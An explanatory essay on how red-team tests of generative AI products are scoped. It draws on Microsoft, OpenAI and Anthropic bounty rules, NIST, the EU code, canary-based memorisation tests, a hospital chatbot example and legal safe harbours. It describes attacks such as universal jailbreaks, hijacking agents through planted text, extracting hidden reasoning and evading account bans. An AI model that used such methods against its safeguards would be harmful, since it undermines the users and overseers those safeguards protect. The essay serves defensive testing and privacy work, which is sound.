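*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's red team plans its work. The team describes every attack by the target system, the person the team imitates, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It starts planning with the impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the second use could do far more damage.

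A red team can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft tests what happens when ordinary users run into a failure by accident, and considers harmful content that reaches them probably worse than the same content forced out by an attacker. A privacy test that covers only attackers would miss failures such as a patient asking about an appointment and seeing someone else's.

Microsoft's red team mostly tests whole products instead of models alone. In a video-processing application, it found an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal resources, a flaw that questioning the model would not have revealed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise assuming that a model will reveal any private information it is given along with untrusted text. A chatbot that looks up records while it answers therefore needs a different test from one that may have memorised records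 during training.

OpenAI pays more attention to which version of a model the testers receive. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compare the options:

| Version tested | What the test can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of dangerous abilities | How the finished product will behave, and often the model's full abilities |
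| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether training it to refuse has worked so far | Most of the defences around the model |
| Unreleased model with its filters | How well the model and filters work together | Monitoring and bans, which may not be running yet |
| Released product | The defences that customers and attackers actually meet | Any chance to fix a flaw before the public has access |

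Results from an early version of a model may be out of date by the time the product is released. To make an exercise useful for longer, OpenAI turns some of the testers' prompts into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. It also suggests testing whether a model can produce private information or help someone find it. A usable scope would have to specify the data and the attacker.

### What the bounty programmes pay for

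A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. A separate policy, updated in May 2026, covers the security of Anthropic's software. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March, alongside its existing security programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

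| Programme | Pays for | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Flaws in Anthropic's own information systems |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, ways to evade account bans | Jailbreaks |
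| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | Models not on its current list |

The scope of a red-team exercise can be very narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 in one desktop program. To win, a tester had to find one prompt that got answers to five questions, each from a clean chat, without setting off moderation. The moderation condition makes the test more realistic, because real attackers also want to avoid notice. But splitting a harmful task across several conversations would not have qualified, so an unclaimed prize would be almost no evidence about whether that method works.

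OpenAI's safety programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. Engineers can easily reproduce attacks that reliable, but less reliable attacks can also do serious harm. If an attacker plants malicious text where 10,000 people's agents will read it, an attack that works 10% of the time will still hijack about 1,000 of them.

The same programme pays for reports of leaked reasoning and ways around account restrictions, two weaknesses behind the copying campaigns of 2026. None of the four explicitly lists memorised training data. Someone who found a new version of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT could argue that it exposed proprietary information, or ask OpenAI to consider it as a special case. OpenAI's older security rules, used in 2024, said the company might occasionally reward academic research on training data disclosure.

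Both companies restrict what testers may publish. Members of Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they took part. They need permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's biology testers also sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is reasonable to keep a working method of getting help with a weapon secret, but these restrictions also mean the public must rely on each company for any account of what its programme found, including how many people tried and failed.

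Anthropic lets researchers publish ordinary security flaws once it gives written permission, but its policy sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required permission, which the company aimed to give within 90 days.

### What NIST and the EU code add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary for these decisions. Its 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by when they occur in the model's life. For generative AI, the goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, breach privacy or enable misuse. With these terms, a scope could include privacy attacks by someone who can only send queries and exclude attacks by someone who can alter the training data.

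NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including data privacy and information security. It also discusses who should do the testing, since specialists and members of the public notice different problems. The profile is voluntary and doesn't set a query budget or a pass mark.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about testing conditions. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover a hospital that adapts a model for its own use.

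Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company has in mind. For most risks, an appropriate minimum for this work is 20 business days. Where appropriate, testers also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, including its logits and reasoning traces.

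The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Privacy appears only in a longer list of examples that signatories draw on when they look for other risks, so the code does not guarantee a privacy test.

### Canaries, membership inference and extraction

Developers can measure memorisation without using anyone's secrets. They add invented strings, called canaries, to the training data and then check how well the model remembers them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the usual measure, exposure, in 2019, before their work on GPT-2 and ChatGPT:

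exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

Suppose each canary is an invented patient's name followed by a random eight-digit record number. The tester uses the model to score all 100 million possible numbers, then ranks them from most to least likely. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 26.6 bits, the maximum, and if it ranks thousandth, 16.6 bits.

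A number that was never in the training data is equally likely to have any rank. Half of such numbers will have an exposure below one bit, and only about one in a thousand will reach ten bits, so the tester knows how unlikely a high score is to occur by luck. Scoring all 100 million numbers for every canary takes a lot of computing. Testers can score a random sample instead, but then they can't measure the highest exposures precisely. Both methods require the model's probabilities, which most outside testers no longer get.

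A number with high exposure can still be unlikely to leak. The planted number may be the most likely of the 100 million and still have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, because the model would usually write something other than a record number.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or something close to it, and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well. One way is to compare the model's score on the record with that of a similar model that wasn't trained on it, since some records are easy for any model to predict. Membership inference reveals less than extraction but can still do harm. If a model was trained only on notes from an HIV clinic, knowing that somebody's note was in the training data reveals that the person was a patient there.

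To test whether an attack can identify which medical notes a model was trained on, developers run it on notes used in training and on similar notes they kept out. Suppose the attack flags 5% of the training notes and 0.1% of the others. If half the notes an attacker checks were in the training data, 98% of the flags are right. If only 1% were, about a third are right. The two sets also have to match in date and type. If the notes kept out are all from a later year, the attack may be detecting new drug names rather than whether a note was used in training.

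An extraction attempt comes closest to the harm, because the tester tries to make the service write out the private text. A success needs little interpretation, but a failure may mean that the model never memorised the text, that a filter blocked it, or that the tester used the wrong approach. Exposure helps distinguish between these explanations.

### A hospital chatbot, step by step

Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot on the notes of 200,000 patients to help staff draft letters. The hospital wants to know whether a curious employee with an ordinary account could get the chatbot to reveal a patient's details.

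Before training the chatbot, the hospital invents 300 patients with random record numbers. It adds 100 of them to the notes once, 100 four times and 100 sixteen times, because models memorise repeated text more readily and staff often copy old notes into new ones. It invents another 100 patients as controls and leaves them out of the data. The invented notes, called canaries, should look real, but they must not contain treatment advice, which the chatbot might later repeat to a doctor.

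The hospital sets the query budget at 10,000 requests, which would take an employee more than three months at 100 a day. For each attempt, the testers pick a canary and a line of questioning at random and start a new conversation. They do the first run with the output filter off and the second with it on. An attempt succeeds if the chatbot writes the canary's full record number. A guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so even one success would be strong evidence of memorisation.

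A program can recognise the canaries, so nobody has to read 10,000 answers. The testers can continue after extracting one because no real patient is involved. If the program finds a real patient's name, the testers stop that line of testing and tell the hospital's privacy officer the same day. They record what kind of information leaked and how, and delete the text.

Suppose that the first run produces no leaks. The highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

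(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 independent attempts, p is about 0.0003, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.03%. If one attempt had leaked, the best estimate would be 0.01% and the upper limit about 0.05%.

A supplier that sold the same chatbot to hundreds of hospitals might handle a million queries a day. At the upper limit of 0.03%, that would mean 300 leaks a day, though the true number could be zero. Most staff aren't trying to extract records. If one query in 1,000 resembled the test attempts, the upper limit would be 0.3 leaks a day, or about 110 a year.

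To bring the limit down to one leak in a million attempts, the testers would need three million attempts without a leak. If each answer had 200 tokens, the output would cost about $6,000 at the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens, which is cheap for a large supplier.

More attempts would still test only the same 300 invented people. None of the 100 canaries that were planted only once leaked in the roughly 33 attempts made on each. By the same rule, up to 3% of similar records might still leak under those conditions, which would be 6,000 of the hospital's 200,000 patients. To lower that limit to one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 canaries, enough to distort the training data. The model may also memorise real notes more easily than invented ones, particularly those of a patient with a rare disease.

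The exposure scores could change the conclusion. If the canaries planted once score no higher than the controls, but those planted sixteen times have a typical exposure of 20 bits, the model has memorised repeated lines, even though the testers couldn't get it to write them. The hospital could remove the repetition from its notes and retrain the model. It would then have to repeat the test, because removing duplicates made little difference to the Pythia models.

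### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

These results also have legal consequences for a European hospital. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so the hospital needs to know whether the finished model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this question in December 2024.

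According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, against all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

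Some models can't qualify, however well they do in tests. If the hospital designed its chatbot to answer questions about named patients from what it learned in training, the model would contain personal data by design. A chatbot that had learned only how to write letters might qualify.

An output filter helps with only half of the EDPB's requirement, because it may stop a user from obtaining a record through queries but can't stop someone who has the model file from extracting one. The hospital would therefore also have to examine the model directly, for instance by measuring exposure. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which an unknown number of people may attack in unknown ways.

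The 10,000 failed attempts would support the hospital's case but would not prove it. The EDPB gives no numerical limit for "insignificant", and one patient's record could leak easily even if the average rate were 0.03%. The EDPB also says that tests against known attacks are evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It lists several attacks that a developer might test, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text.

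Regulators may also ask who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If they can't confirm from the documents that the hospital took effective measures, they can find that it failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no record has leaked. The scope is therefore worth keeping as part of the hospital's legal evidence.

### Handling the data that testers recover

Bounty rules require testers to stop much earlier than a researcher would like. Anthropic's security policy forbids testers to keep any data they collect and requires them to report anything they see by accident. OpenAI's 2024 rules required them to stop testing as soon as a flaw exposed other people's data, report the flaw and delete every copy of the data. Stopping early limits the harm to the people whose data is exposed, but a tester who stops at the first record can't tell how many people the flaw exposes.

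The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT could not have estimated the size of the leak under such a rule. Canaries avoid the conflict when the developer runs the test, but outsiders can't add them to a model that is already trained. As a compromise, the EU code lets evaluators who come across confidential user data collect what is necessary, but they must not spread it and must delete it as soon as the law allows. Panfilov and colleagues did much the same when they counted the secrets in published logs and then deleted them.

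Privacy laws may also require the company to report a data breach, and it isn't always clear whether a researcher's access during a test counts as one. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, says clear written authorisation may help show that the access was legitimate research.

### Outside testers whose work looks like abuse

Researchers who test a service uninvited have no agreed scope to protect them. Monitoring can wrongly flag their queries as attempts to copy the model, so they risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued for breaching the provider's terms or an anti-hacking law.

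In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from looking for safety flaws at all. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from being closed. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from cutting off their access halfway through a study.

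Longpre and colleagues also objected to companies deciding for themselves who had acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A company has an obvious interest in ruling against researchers whose work embarrasses it. But if anyone could claim protection by calling themselves a researcher, people trying to copy a model would do so too. Longpre and colleagues therefore tied the protection to conduct, such as following the reporting rules.

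The US Department of Justice had already reduced the criminal risk in 2022, when, according to CyberScoop, it announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. That left some doubt about whether the policy covered people who study bias, harmful answers or memorised text, because these may not count as security flaws.

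In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research on AI systems, including attempts to get past their safeguards. Under its terms, a company can't withdraw the protection afterwards or decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. Adopting the promise is optional and doesn't widen a programme's scope, so if a company's bounty excludes jailbreaks, they remain excluded.

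Under Anthropic's policy of May 2026, whether a researcher acted in good faith is still left to the company's "sole determination". Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow the policy, but the programme covers software flaws, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. OpenAI's 2024 rules went further in one respect by extending legal protection to research on its models' behaviour, even though such findings earned no reward.

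OpenAI's later rules can seem to conflict. Its safety bounty has invited reports of leaked reasoning since March 2026, but its usage policies have forbidden attempts to extract protected reasoning since November. The bounty rules may prevail, because the 2024 version took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements and SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the same rules as the security programme, with additions. A tester would still be wise to get written confirmation before starting.

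The EU code comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow its conditions, which should rule out closing their accounts. Signatories also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, about half the 90 days allowed by several researchers who attacked ChatGPT and other models. But companies choose these evaluators, using criteria they must publish. A student who finds a leak while using a personal account has no such promise unless the company's own rules provide one.
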